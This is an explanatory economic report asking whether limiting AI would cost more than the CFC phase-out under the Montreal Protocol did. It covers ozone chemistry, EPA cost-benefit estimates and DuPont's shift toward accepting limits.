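# The Economic Stakes of Limiting AI Compared with Phasing Out CFCs

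## What were CFCs, and what does it mean to forgo a technology's benefits?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foams, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments signed in 1987, first cut the production of CFCs and later ended almost all of it. Because the treaty worked, people debating whether governments could limit artificial intelligence (AI) often cite it. A common reply is that CFCs were a minor product with ready replacements, while AI may change the whole economy. Whether that reply is right depends on what a society loses when it limits a technology, which is harder to measure than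 the size of an industry.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley Jr. first made CFCs in 1928, while working for General Motors. He wanted a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic, according to *Four before Forty* (2025), a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont soon produced the new compounds under the name Freon. They were stable and safe to handle, so other industries began using them as aerosol propellants, as the gas that expands foam, as solvents in electronics, and in sterilizing hospital equipment.

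That stability is also the source of the trouble. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and set chlorine atoms free. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which forms more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine. The chlorine can then repeat the cycle, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a much larger amount of ozone.

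The loss matters because ozone absorbs part of the ultraviolet band called UV-B, which damages DNA. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence before it put the treaty into American law. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) cites studies predicting that each 1 percent rise in UV-B would increase the more common, less deadly skin cancers by about 1 to 3 percent. It also lists cataracts, lower crop yields and harm to fish larvae. The gases last for many decades, some for over a century. The EPA calculated that the world would have to cut emissions by about 85 percent just to hold the two main CFCs at their existing concentrations.

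### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published the paper that set out this mechanism. They predicted it from laboratory chemistry and models of the atmosphere, and nobody had yet observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer. US production of the two main CFCs peaked that year at 376 million kilograms, 56 percent of which went into spray cans.

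The retreat from CFCs began with spray cans, and consumers acted before governments did. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), traces the phase-outs to boycotts of CFC sprays in the 1970s. Makers of pump sprays and of aerosols with other propellants advertised that their products contained no CFCs. In March 1978 the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned CFC propellants in all "non-essential" sprays, mainly deodorants, hair sprays, household cleaners and pesticides. The CPSC estimated that these sprays made up a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans Americans bought each year; most of the others already used different propellants. The ban cut aerosol use of CFCs by roughly 95 percent and eliminated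 nearly half of all US CFC consumption, according to an EPA rule in the Federal Register (1993). Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden passed their own bans.

World use of CFCs then stayed about level until the early 1980s, when demand from air conditioning, refrigeration, foam and electronics pushed it up again.

In 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, showed in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring, by as much as half in later estimates. No model had predicted this loss, which became known as the ozone hole. Its cause was still in dispute when about two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. A scientific panel did not publish the clear link between CFCs and the hole until March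 1988.

The treaty's first version froze CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. It also froze the use of halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, from about 1992. Stabilizing concentrations required an 85 percent cut, so a 50 percent cut could only slow the build-up. In 1990 the parties met in London and decided to end CFC production, by 2000 in industrial countries. Two years later they moved that date up to 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. IGSD reports that by August 2026 the world had almost completely phased out nearly 100 fluorinated gases (CFCs and their replacements).

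### What a limit takes away

A limit, meaning any binding rule that delays, caps or bans the making or use of a technology, removes benefits along with harm. But people do not stop wanting cold food or hair spray when the rule takes effect. They turn to the next best thing that the rule still allows, and what they lose is the gap between the two. This gap is the forgone benefit:

Forgone benefit = value with the technology − value with the best permitted alternative

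Value here means what users gain minus the full cost of providing it. Neither term includes the harm that the limit prevents, because that counts as a benefit of the limit. The best permitted alternative need not be a new invention. When the EPA estimated the cost of cutting CFCs, it considered less damaging chemicals, recycling the CFCs already in use, and giving up some products entirely.

An example with invented numbers shows why the gap differs from the figures people usually quote. Suppose a country makes a million refrigerators a year, and keeping food cold over the life of one refrigerator is worth $5,000 to a household. A model with CFCs costs $1,000 to make and run, including $5 for the CFCs. A model with a permitted refrigerant works just as well and costs $1,030. Suppose also that the only CFC maker makes $1 million a year in profit, and that investors value the company at ten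 times its yearly profit.

| Quantity | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CFC sales | $5 × 1 million | $5 million |
| Market value of the CFC maker | $1 million × 10 | $10 million |
| Value of refrigeration itself | ($5,000 − $1,000) × 1 million | $4 billion |
| Forgone benefit of a CFC ban | ($4,000 − $3,970) × 1 million | $30 million |

The loss from a ban depends almost entirely on how good the alternative is, and it can be larger or smaller than CFC sales. Here the ban costs six times what the CFCs sold for, but if the new model cost only $1 more than the old one, the loss would be $1 million, a fifth of sales. The company's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect one firm to earn, and that firm might lose everything or might profit from selling the replacement. A ban on CFCs would put the $4 billion at risk only if no other refrigerant worked. If households then fell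 back on iceboxes worth $1,500 each after costs, the forgone benefit would be $2.5 billion, more than eighty times the loss in the original example, even though CFC sales and the company's valuation would be the same.

The same ban can therefore cost far more at one time than at another. In 1928, the alternatives to CFCs could burn or poison people. Sixty years later, chemists had better candidates, and the prospect of a limit on CFCs gave companies a reason to look for more.

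In its 1988 analysis, the EPA used a similar idea, counting as "social costs" only the extra resources needed to supply consumers with equivalent goods and services. Limiting a product also makes it scarce and raises its price, which moves money from buyers to sellers or to the government. The EPA left these transfers out of social costs because one group gains what another loses.

The American spray-can ban is a clear case of a small forgone benefit. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), released the day the ban began, said that consumers might notice no difference because many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. The EPA had every reason to describe its own ban as painless, but the release also reports that CFC emissions from aerosols had dropped from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before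 any ban was in force. Some of those who switched early were worried about ozone, so the drop does not prove that the replacements were just as good, but it suggests that they were good enough for a great many people. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, car air conditioners and electronics plants, which made up most of what remained for the treaty to deal with.

### General-purpose technologies

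For some technologies, the second term of the formula is very hard to fill in. In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far.

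Most of the value of such a technology falls outside the accounts of the companies that sell it. Electric motors let factory owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a central steam-driven shaft, which made cars and cloth cheaper. To calculate the total value of electricity, an economist would have to trace its use through every industry and guess what each would have done with steam and gas instead.

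Timing adds to the difficulty. On his technology blog, Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who wrote that general-purpose technologies need "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" before they pay off. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and reorganizing its work bears the cost at once and sees the output later, so early statistics can make the technology look worse than it is. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity slowed more in the era of information technology than in that of electricity, though they judged information technology the more "revolutionary".

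CFCs were also used in many industries, but they had a short list of separate uses. Engineers working for the EPA could estimate the cost of a replacement for each one (rigid foam, flexible foam, car air conditioning, refrigeration, sterilants, solvents). Nobody can do that for uses that haven't been invented yet, which may account for much of a general-purpose technology's value. Even so, limiting part of a general-purpose technology can cost little, just as a country can ban one type of light bulb without losing the value of electricity.

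### The claim about CFCs and AI

This report tests the claim that governments could limit CFCs because they gave up little, whereas limiting AI would require them to give up a great deal.

The first half has serious support. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement that the United States refused to ratify. He argues that how each treaty fared depended largely on American decisions, and that the United States made those decisions by weighing its own costs and benefits. Montreal's benefits to the United States "dwarfed" its costs, while prominent analyses suggested the reverse for Kyoto. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also lists "identifiable alternative technologies" among the conditions that let the Montreal Protocol work, alongside scientific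 consensus and help for poorer countries.

AI now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year, and the strongest statements about forgoing its benefits come from people close to the industry or to government. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to restrain at all. He means this as a warning, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls it his bleakest passage. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, went further, saying that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, argues more analytically that AI has no close substitute for economic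 or military purposes, so anyone who holds back risks falling behind.

These are judgments about how much is at stake, not estimates of forgone benefit. Sunstein's explanation also rests on the ratio of benefits to costs rather than on low cost alone. A treaty that cost far more than Montreal could have had the same appeal if it had prevented far more harm. So even if AI is worth vastly more than CFCs were, something else has to connect that value to the failure of limits, and it could do so in three places.

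A limit on a technology is worth having when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the forgone benefit. The more valuable the technology, the more expected harm a limit must prevent to be justified, but whether it would prevent that much is a separate question.

Another is domestic politics, where who loses matters as well as how much. The transfers that the EPA left out of its calculations matter here, because a company that stands to lose profits will fight a limit even if society as a whole loses nothing from it.

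The last is bargaining between states. Sunstein points out that the United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined. Montreal was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes nearly the opposite situation for AI, in which each state is afraid to be the one that stops. If that description is right, a limit could make the world as a whole better off and still fail, because no state would want to go first.

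## How large was the CFC business, and what did giving it up cost?

CFC sales were small, which is usually what people have in mind when they call CFCs a minor product. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year. About a year later, *Time* magazine put it at "some $2.2 billion". Neither article explains its figure, but a rough check suggests that both are worldwide totals. Manufacturers made more than a million tons of CFCs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, from September 1987. A million metric tons is 2.2 billion pounds, and the most common CFCs sold for a little under a dollar a pound, so that amount would have sold for roughly $2 billion.

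That price comes from Ben Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* (1994), a critical study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lieberman put US output before the limits at 650 to 700 million pounds a year, so American sales came to less than $700 million. Citing the Congressional Research Service, he also wrote that Americans owned about $135 billion worth of air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment, much of which could run only on CFCs. That is about two hundred times the value of annual sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* (1994) reported that CFCs were still used in 160 million refrigerators in homes and 5 million in businesses, the air conditioners of over 140 million vehicles, and some 80,000 cooling systems in large buildings.

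The conversions in this table use US consumer prices and are approximate.

| Measure | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World CFC sales, late 1980s | $2.2–2.7 billion a year | $6–8 billion | 0.01% of world GDP |
| US CFC sales before the limits | under $0.7 billion a year | under $2 billion | 0.01% of US GDP |
| US cooling equipment, early 1990s | $135 billion in total | $300 billion | 2% of one year's US GDP |

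Sales recur every year, whereas owners had built up their stock of equipment over decades. Spread over a working life of 15 years, the equipment's $135 billion value comes to $9 billion a year, or a little over 0.1 percent of US GDP. Neither the sales nor the equipment figure measures the benefit lost by giving up CFCs. The equipment figure would come close only if every machine had stopped working on the day of the ban. The number of jobs at risk doesn't measure the loss either. Sunstein recounts that European industry warned of losing tens of thousands of jobs, but a worker who fills refrigerators with a CFC can usually fill them with another gas.

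### How the EPA estimated the cost

The EPA's 1988 analysis is the most detailed attempt of its time to measure the real loss. The EPA assumed that without limits, CFC use would grow by about 4 percent a year until 2000 and by 2.5 percent a year until 2050, then level off. Half the ozone layer would then be gone before 2100. The depletion might have been larger, but the EPA capped it at 50 percent because of limitations in its model. Americans born before 2075 would develop nearly 178 million extra cases of the common skin cancers and 890,000 extra melanomas, and about 3.7 million of them would die as a result.

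The EPA compared seven options with this baseline. The mildest was a freeze on CFC use at 1986 levels. Under the strictest, every party carried out the treaty, and the United States went further by cutting its own use by 80 percent. Under another, only the United States made the treaty's cuts.

To estimate costs, the EPA's contractors divided CFC use into 74 applications and listed nearly 900 ways of using less, from putting covers on solvent tanks to blowing foam with a different gas. They dropped about 350 of these because of toxicity, technical problems or expense. For the rest they estimated the cost of equipment, materials, labor, energy, research and training. About 300 measures survived a further round, in which the EPA removed options that competed with better ones. It then calculated a trigger price for each measure, meaning the rise in the price of CFCs that would make the measure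 worthwhile for a firm. Leaving taxes aside:

Trigger price = yearly cost of the measure ÷ kilograms of CFC it saves each year

The EPA sorted the measures by trigger price and added them, starting with the lowest, until they saved enough CFCs to meet the cut the treaty required. The trigger price of the last measure needed set the price for everyone. From 1998, on cautious assumptions, that measure was a new refrigerant for car air conditioners, which would pay for itself once CFCs cost $5.48 a kilogram more than before.

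Much depended on how quickly firms would act, so the EPA ran the whole exercise twice. These are its results for the option closest to the treaty, in 1985 dollars:

| US effects of the treaty option | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in CFC price, 1989 | $6.69 per kg | none |
| Social costs to 2000 | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Transfers to 2000 | $7.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
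| Social costs to 2075 | $39.5 billion | $20.8 billion |

With fast adoption, the price of CFCs would not rise until 1993, because enough of the measures cost nothing or saved money. Transfers can make a limit feel more expensive than it is. In 1989, with slow adoption, firms would spend only $47 million on reducing their CFC use, since a freeze requires little reduction. But they would pay sellers an extra $2 billion for the now-scarce CFCs they still bought.

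US social costs through 2075 ranged from $7–19 billion for the freeze to $24–65 billion for the strictest option, although another table in the analysis gives $32 billion as the low end for the strictest option. These are present values, meaning the EPA discounted future costs to their worth in the 1980s. Before discounting, the treaty option never cost more than $1.9 billion in a single year, about 0.04 percent of US GDP in 1985.

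### Valuing the deaths avoided

The EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million and raised that figure by about 1.5 percent a year, in line with its forecast for income per person. It valued non-fatal skin cancers at the cost of treating them, ignoring pain and suffering, and added smaller amounts for cataracts, crops, fish, plastics and ports. Avoided deaths accounted for $3.44 trillion of the $3.575 trillion in total benefits under the treaty option. Across the options, the benefits from avoided cancers ranged from $1.4 trillion, if the United States acted alone, to $3.5 trillion.

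Sunstein uses a simpler table from the economist Scott Barrett, which gives the EPA's estimates for the treaty option as $21 billion in costs and $3,575 billion in benefits. The $21 billion assumes fast adoption. Slow adoption would raise it to $40 billion and lower the ratio of benefits to costs from about 170 to about 90, which would hardly have changed anyone's mind. The range of $24–65 billion is higher because it includes the extra American cuts. The EPA's answer was in doubt only for those cuts. If the United States alone had gone beyond the treaty, it might have gained $11 billion, counting only health benefits, or lost $11 billion.

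Benefits measured in trillions depend heavily on the discount rate. A benefit that arrives in t years is worth this much today, where r is the discount rate:

Present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Take a death avoided in 2060, 75 years after the EPA's base year. By then the $3 million has grown to about $9.2 million. At the EPA's rate of 2 percent, its present value is $2.1 million. At 6 percent it is about $116,000. Costs shrink as well, but they begin at once, while most of the deaths lie many decades ahead. The EPA tested several rates for the treaty option with fast adoption:

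| Discount rate | Value of deaths avoided | Social costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $43,214 billion | $60 billion | 720 |
| 1% | $10,908 billion | $35 billion | 310 |
| 2% | $3,440 billion | $21 billion | 160 |
| 6% | $54 billion | $5 billion | 11 |

The value of a life matters less, because the benefit only rises in proportion to it and is four times as large at $12 million per death as at $3 million. Sunstein cites the economist Stephen DeCanio's 2003 study of the decision. DeCanio examined the choice of a low discount rate, which Sunstein says can suggest altruism toward future generations, though in this case only toward future Americans.

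The decision did not depend on that altruism. When the EPA used a 6 percent discount rate and valued each death at $2 million, the treaty option still returned $36 billion at a cost of $5 billion. Acting alone would have returned the United States $19 billion at the same cost. A separate study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs, whether it used the industry's cost estimates or the EPA's. A senior participant quoted by Sunstein called this study a major break in the debate within the Reagan administration.

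The global evidence is thinner. Sunstein offers a table, based on a 1997 Canadian study, as a rough approximation. In it, the phase-out costs $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, prevents $459 billion of damage to fisheries, farming and materials, and brings about $670 billion in health benefits. The ratio of benefits to costs is nearly 5 to 1, far below the EPA's, mainly because the table includes only 333,500 avoided deaths worldwide, at about $1 million each, while the EPA estimated 3.65 million in the United States alone over a longer period. Such a large gap between estimates of the same harm is a reason to distrust any exact ratio. But in the global table, the savings in fisheries, farming and materials alone are almost twice the cost of the phase-out.

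### Forecasts and outcomes

The CFC industry itself expected a freeze to have a modest cost. In 1987 its trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, estimated that a freeze would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000, the Los Angeles Times reported. The EPA estimated that a freeze would cost $50 million to $692 million over almost the same years.

The CFC phase-out only partly fits the usual story that regulation turns out cheaper than feared. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of marginal cost (the cost of avoiding one more kilogram) with estimates based on later CFC prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for the two main CFCs but a little too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, the month of the EPA's analysis, appear to have been too low.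 Sunstein's remark that innovation made the treaty cheaper than expected therefore holds better for the early forecasts than for the later ones.

Other rules show a similar mixture. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 of 25 rules and underestimated it for 6. Much of the overestimation came from unforeseen inventions. Some came from rules that cut less pollution than planned, which lowers a rule's total cost without making it better value for money. For rules that used economic incentives, as the EPA's tradable CFC quotas did, regulators consistently overestimated the cost per unit.

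By 1994 a full phase-out was under way, and the EPA had raised its cost estimate to $45 billion through 2075, against $32 trillion in benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times. Allowing for inflation, $45 billion is probably within the range the EPA gave in 1988 for halving CFC use.

Lieberman thought the true cost was far higher. He estimated that Americans would pay $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion for cooling alone over the ten years from 1994, or $445 to $994 per household. The largest item was car air conditioning, at $28 billion to $42 billion. He calculated this by assuming that 140 million vehicles would each need two more services, each costing $100 to $150 more than before the phase-out.

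The price of Freon had risen from less than $1 a pound to $20 or more, and a garage owner near Los Angeles was charging over $100 for a refill that had recently cost $40. But much of what drivers paid was a transfer. Congress had put a tax on CFCs, which stood at $4.35 a pound in 1994, and a refill took up to three pounds. Much of the remaining increase reflected scarcity, since the gas was no harder to make. The social cost lay mainly in the mechanics' extra time and the roughly $1,000 machines they had to buy to recover old refrigerant.

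The next largest item was electricity, which Lieberman put at between zero and $32 billion. He acknowledged that recent studies by government and industry had found little or no increase in energy use, but objected that they compared new machines with old ones rather than with the better CFC machines that engineers would have built by then. He was right, and the same objection applies to a later EPA fact sheet. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* credits the phase-out with saving building owners $480 million a year in energy by 2000, after they had converted or replaced 45 percent of their large cooling systems. Some of those savings would have come with any new equipment.

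A further $5–7 billion of Lieberman's total is for HCFCs, related gases with a later deadline. He also lists $0.5–1 billion for 200,000 small businesses at $250 to $500 each, which actually comes to $50–100 million. Removing the costs for cars, electricity and HCFCs and correcting this error leaves about $11–18 billion. That is fairly close to the EPA's 1992 estimate, which Lieberman reports as $9 billion through 2000. His broader complaint has some merit, since the EPA did leave out temporary layoffs, administrative costs and unknown hazards from the substitutes. But even his highest total, spread over ten years, is about 0.14 percent of US GDP a year.

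### Why the cost stayed low

American equipment containing CFCs was worth $135 billion, but giving up the chemicals still cost little, partly because they made up a tiny part of the equipment's cost. The CFC refrigerant in a car air conditioner had been worth less than $3. The main substitute cost $7 a pound in 1994, or about $21 per air conditioner. Redesign added more. Carmakers spent several hundred million dollars on new systems and assembly lines, and at least one early refrigerator without CFCs sold for $100 more than a similar model with them. Most refrigerators cost $500 to $1,500, and people kept buying them.

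CFCs were also so cheap that people wasted them. In 1988 mechanics routinely let leftover CFCs escape when they recharged a car's air conditioner, because the gas was not worth saving, the Los Angeles Times reported. Much of the early reduction could come from ending such waste.

The treaty limited the total amount of CFCs but left open who should give them up. In the EPA's slow-adoption forecast for 1989, makers of foam packaging would cut their use by 64 percent from what it would otherwise have been and users of solvents by 49 percent, but refrigeration would cut only 8 percent and car air conditioning 2 percent. Industries with easy alternatives switched first, which left CFCs for those that had none yet. Some companies that switched early saved money. AT&T stopped using CFCs in 1993, a year ahead of its own target, by cleaning circuit boards with water and plant-based solvents. Rocketdyne,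 an aerospace company in California, began washing metal parts with a vibrating-water technique used in denture cleaners.

Owners of equipment also had time to replace it, because the law banned the production of CFCs but not their use. A household could keep its old refrigerator until it wore out. Fewer than 5 percent of refrigerators ever needed more refrigerant, Lieberman noted, and Americans were buying nearly 10 million new refrigerators and freezers a year anyway. The cost fell mostly on owners of machines that leaked and were expensive to replace, such as car air conditioners and the cooling systems of large buildings.

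A tighter schedule would have cost more. The EPA tested what would happen if the new chemicals arrived two years late and firms were slow to take other measures. Firms would not have had enough ways to meet the treaty's 20 percent cut in 1993, and the price increase would have hit the $50-a-kilogram ceiling in the EPA's model. Costs through 2000 would have risen by 56 percent, to $4.25 billion. If firms had quickly taken the measures already available, the same delay would have added only about 2 percent.

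## Why did CFC producers come to accept limits?

Giving up CFCs cost society little, yet the companies that made them fought limits from 1974 until 1986. Then DuPont, the largest of them, endorsed an international cap, and eighteen months later it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) give the fullest explanation in *There's Money in the Air*, which relies partly on the recollections of DuPont officials. They argue that limits appealed to DuPont because it earned little from CFCs and could expect to earn more from substitutes.

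### How CFCs became a poor business

In the mid-1970s, DuPont owned more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By 1988 its CFC sales were $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. That was only 2 percent of the company's revenue (Smith 1998), and very little of it was profit. After-tax operating income from CFCs was 1.6 percent of sales in the late 1970s and 3 percent in the early 1980s. Even at 3 percent, sales of $600 million would yield $18 million a year. DuPont wrote in its 1992 environmental report that ending production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results."

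Profits were thin largely because demand for CFCs in spray cans had fallen. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk three years before the federal ban. By the time of the ban, DuPont had lost a third of that business, by Smith's count. Factories that had supplied the spray-can trade were now partly idle, so a company that raised its price would lose customers to a rival with spare capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe show that CFC prices, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but it also had to give large customers discounts. Patents offered no protection, since they had expired in the 1940s.

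The British and French governments rejected a ban like the American one, so their main producers, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and Atochem, went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

### Twelve years of resistance

DuPont still defended this small and unrewarding business. After 1974 it urged Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence, while chemical companies funded $3–5 million of academic research. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend limits beyond spray cans, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a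 lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal.

DuPont also stopped funding research on replacements after the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4 percent in the early 1980s and the new Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation. The company had identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Sources disagree on how much it had been spending. Smith gives $3–4 million a year, or at most $20 million over five years, whereas Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives $70 million for the second half of the 1970s.

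Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, said the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Customers would not pay several times as much for a gas that did the same job, so the substitutes had no market without a law limiting CFCs. But while nobody was selling them, the industry could tell lawmakers that a limit was impractical.

European producers held out longer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the European Community based its position largely on data from ICI, Atochem and the German company Hoechst, which wanted to keep their dominance of the market and put off the cost of switching. Company executives often served on official delegations, he says, and the Americans once came across an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. He also says that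 in 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, and that American chemical manufacturers paid for its work instead.

Benedick was describing his opponents, but Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives some support to his picture of Britain. In March 1987, during the negotiations, a trade minister who was asked about the effect of British cuts said that nobody could quantify what a single country's precautions would achieve (Hansard, 1987). Two years later the government still withheld Britain's CFC production figures as commercially confidential (Hansard, 1989). Britain's view carried extra weight because the Community's committee of environment ministers worked by consensus, which allowed one country to block a decision.

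### A market that depended on law

The two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, were commodities sold in bulk at low prices. Their replacements required difficult chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could make them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected the replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the old CFCs. DuPont published an estimate of 2 to 5 times, according to a White House background paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). By 1994, the main substitute cost 5 or 6 times the old CFC price, after adjusting for inflation.

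At five times the price, DuPont could lose four-fifths of its volume and still take in as much money. The substitutes also cost more to make, so a higher price did not guarantee a higher profit, but with fewer competitors DuPont could hope to keep more of its revenue as profit. The head of its Freon division spoke of "tremendous market potential" once governments regulated most CFCs out of existence, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. An international limit would also bind European companies, which could have gone on selling CFCs under a purely American one. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

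Developing substitutes was risky, however. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that one promising solvent DuPont tested had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. By 1993, Smith notes, the company had invested more than $500 million in alternatives, equal to nearly thirty years of profit from its CFC business at $18 million a year. Some of the expected market never appeared. Electronics companies gave up CFC solvents without waiting for DuPont's replacement, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC trade. DuPont had also planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, but Congress limited those too.

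### Why users put up little resistance

The companies that bought CFCs would have to pay the higher prices. They were a much larger part of the economy than the producers and together might have stopped the treaty. But CFCs were such a small part of what they sold that even a tenfold price rise would have added less than $30 to the cost of a car air conditioner. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that spreading the cost so widely weakened resistance. Falkner adds that users were too varied to act together, ranging from small repair shops to large electronics manufacturers. Most took no active part in the dispute until after governments had signed the treaty.

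Users worried more about supply than about price. In March 1988, a spokeswoman for American appliance makers told the Los Angeles Times that the change "wouldn't be such a problem" if substitutes were available in commercial quantities. But Congress had just required her members to make more efficient appliances, and they had planned to do so with better CFC-based insulation. A car industry representative said the industry could tolerate an "orderly" phase-out but warned of trouble for owners of older cars. DuPont's decision to stop production worried large users, its political allies for over a decade, because they had billions of dollars' worth of equipment to service.

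Within about a year, some of these users were setting their own deadlines. General Motors said it would require its 10,000 dealers to recycle CFCs from car air conditioners by 1991, and Nissan promised to stop using CFCs in its air conditioners by 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Major Firms Agree to Cut or End Release of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*.

### The reversals of 1986 and 1988

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began rerunning the atmospheric models with newer production figures. CFC output was growing again, and almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. The company's internal assessment was that production should not rise above its current level, and senior managers agreed. In September, after the Alliance had announced its own change of position, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

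DuPont said it had followed the science. Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both the US government and DuPont. Such influence could have worked through McFarland, an atmospheric scientist employed by DuPont who was later the only industry member of the international panel that assessed the evidence. But in 1986 scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, and evidence alone had not changed the company's position before.

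Fear of stricter American law probably explains the timing better. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that tough domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court order required the agency to propose a decision on further rules by December 1987. The law also made it easy for the EPA to regulate. DuPont preferred to phase out CFCs over 20 to 30 years, but the EPA wanted to do it within a decade, so a treaty that only halved production was milder than what the EPA wanted.

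Profit explains less about why DuPont accepted limits when it did. The company had known about HFC-134a for ten years, and a law could have created a market for it at any time. DuPont also did not seem to be rushing to capture that market. Smith found that until 1988 it spent less than half as much on substitutes, relative to sales, as it spent on research across the whole company. After the treaty, it chose not to raise CFC prices as far as scarcity would have allowed, hoping to keep its customers for the substitutes. This suggests patience more than a plan for quick gains. The prospect of a better business may have made limits acceptable without forcing the decision.

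The second reversal was more sudden. In early March 1988 Heckert, by then chairman, said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three senators had recently written to remind DuPont of its promise from the 1970s. On March 15 the international panel that linked CFCs to the ozone hole reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. On March 24 DuPont called for a complete phase-out.

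A DuPont manager later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the week was decisive, because they think DuPont had chosen its future in 1986. They also point out that DuPont officials knew the findings would bring faster regulation, and that the vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to act before its rivals and take most of the credit. The senators' letter also embarrassed the company. Officials denied that it had influenced them, but when they toured the Senate to explain the new policy, they skipped the senator who had instigated the letter. Still, the science best explains why DuPont moved that month, because the evidence had changed in those three weeks and the economics of CFCs cannot have changed much.

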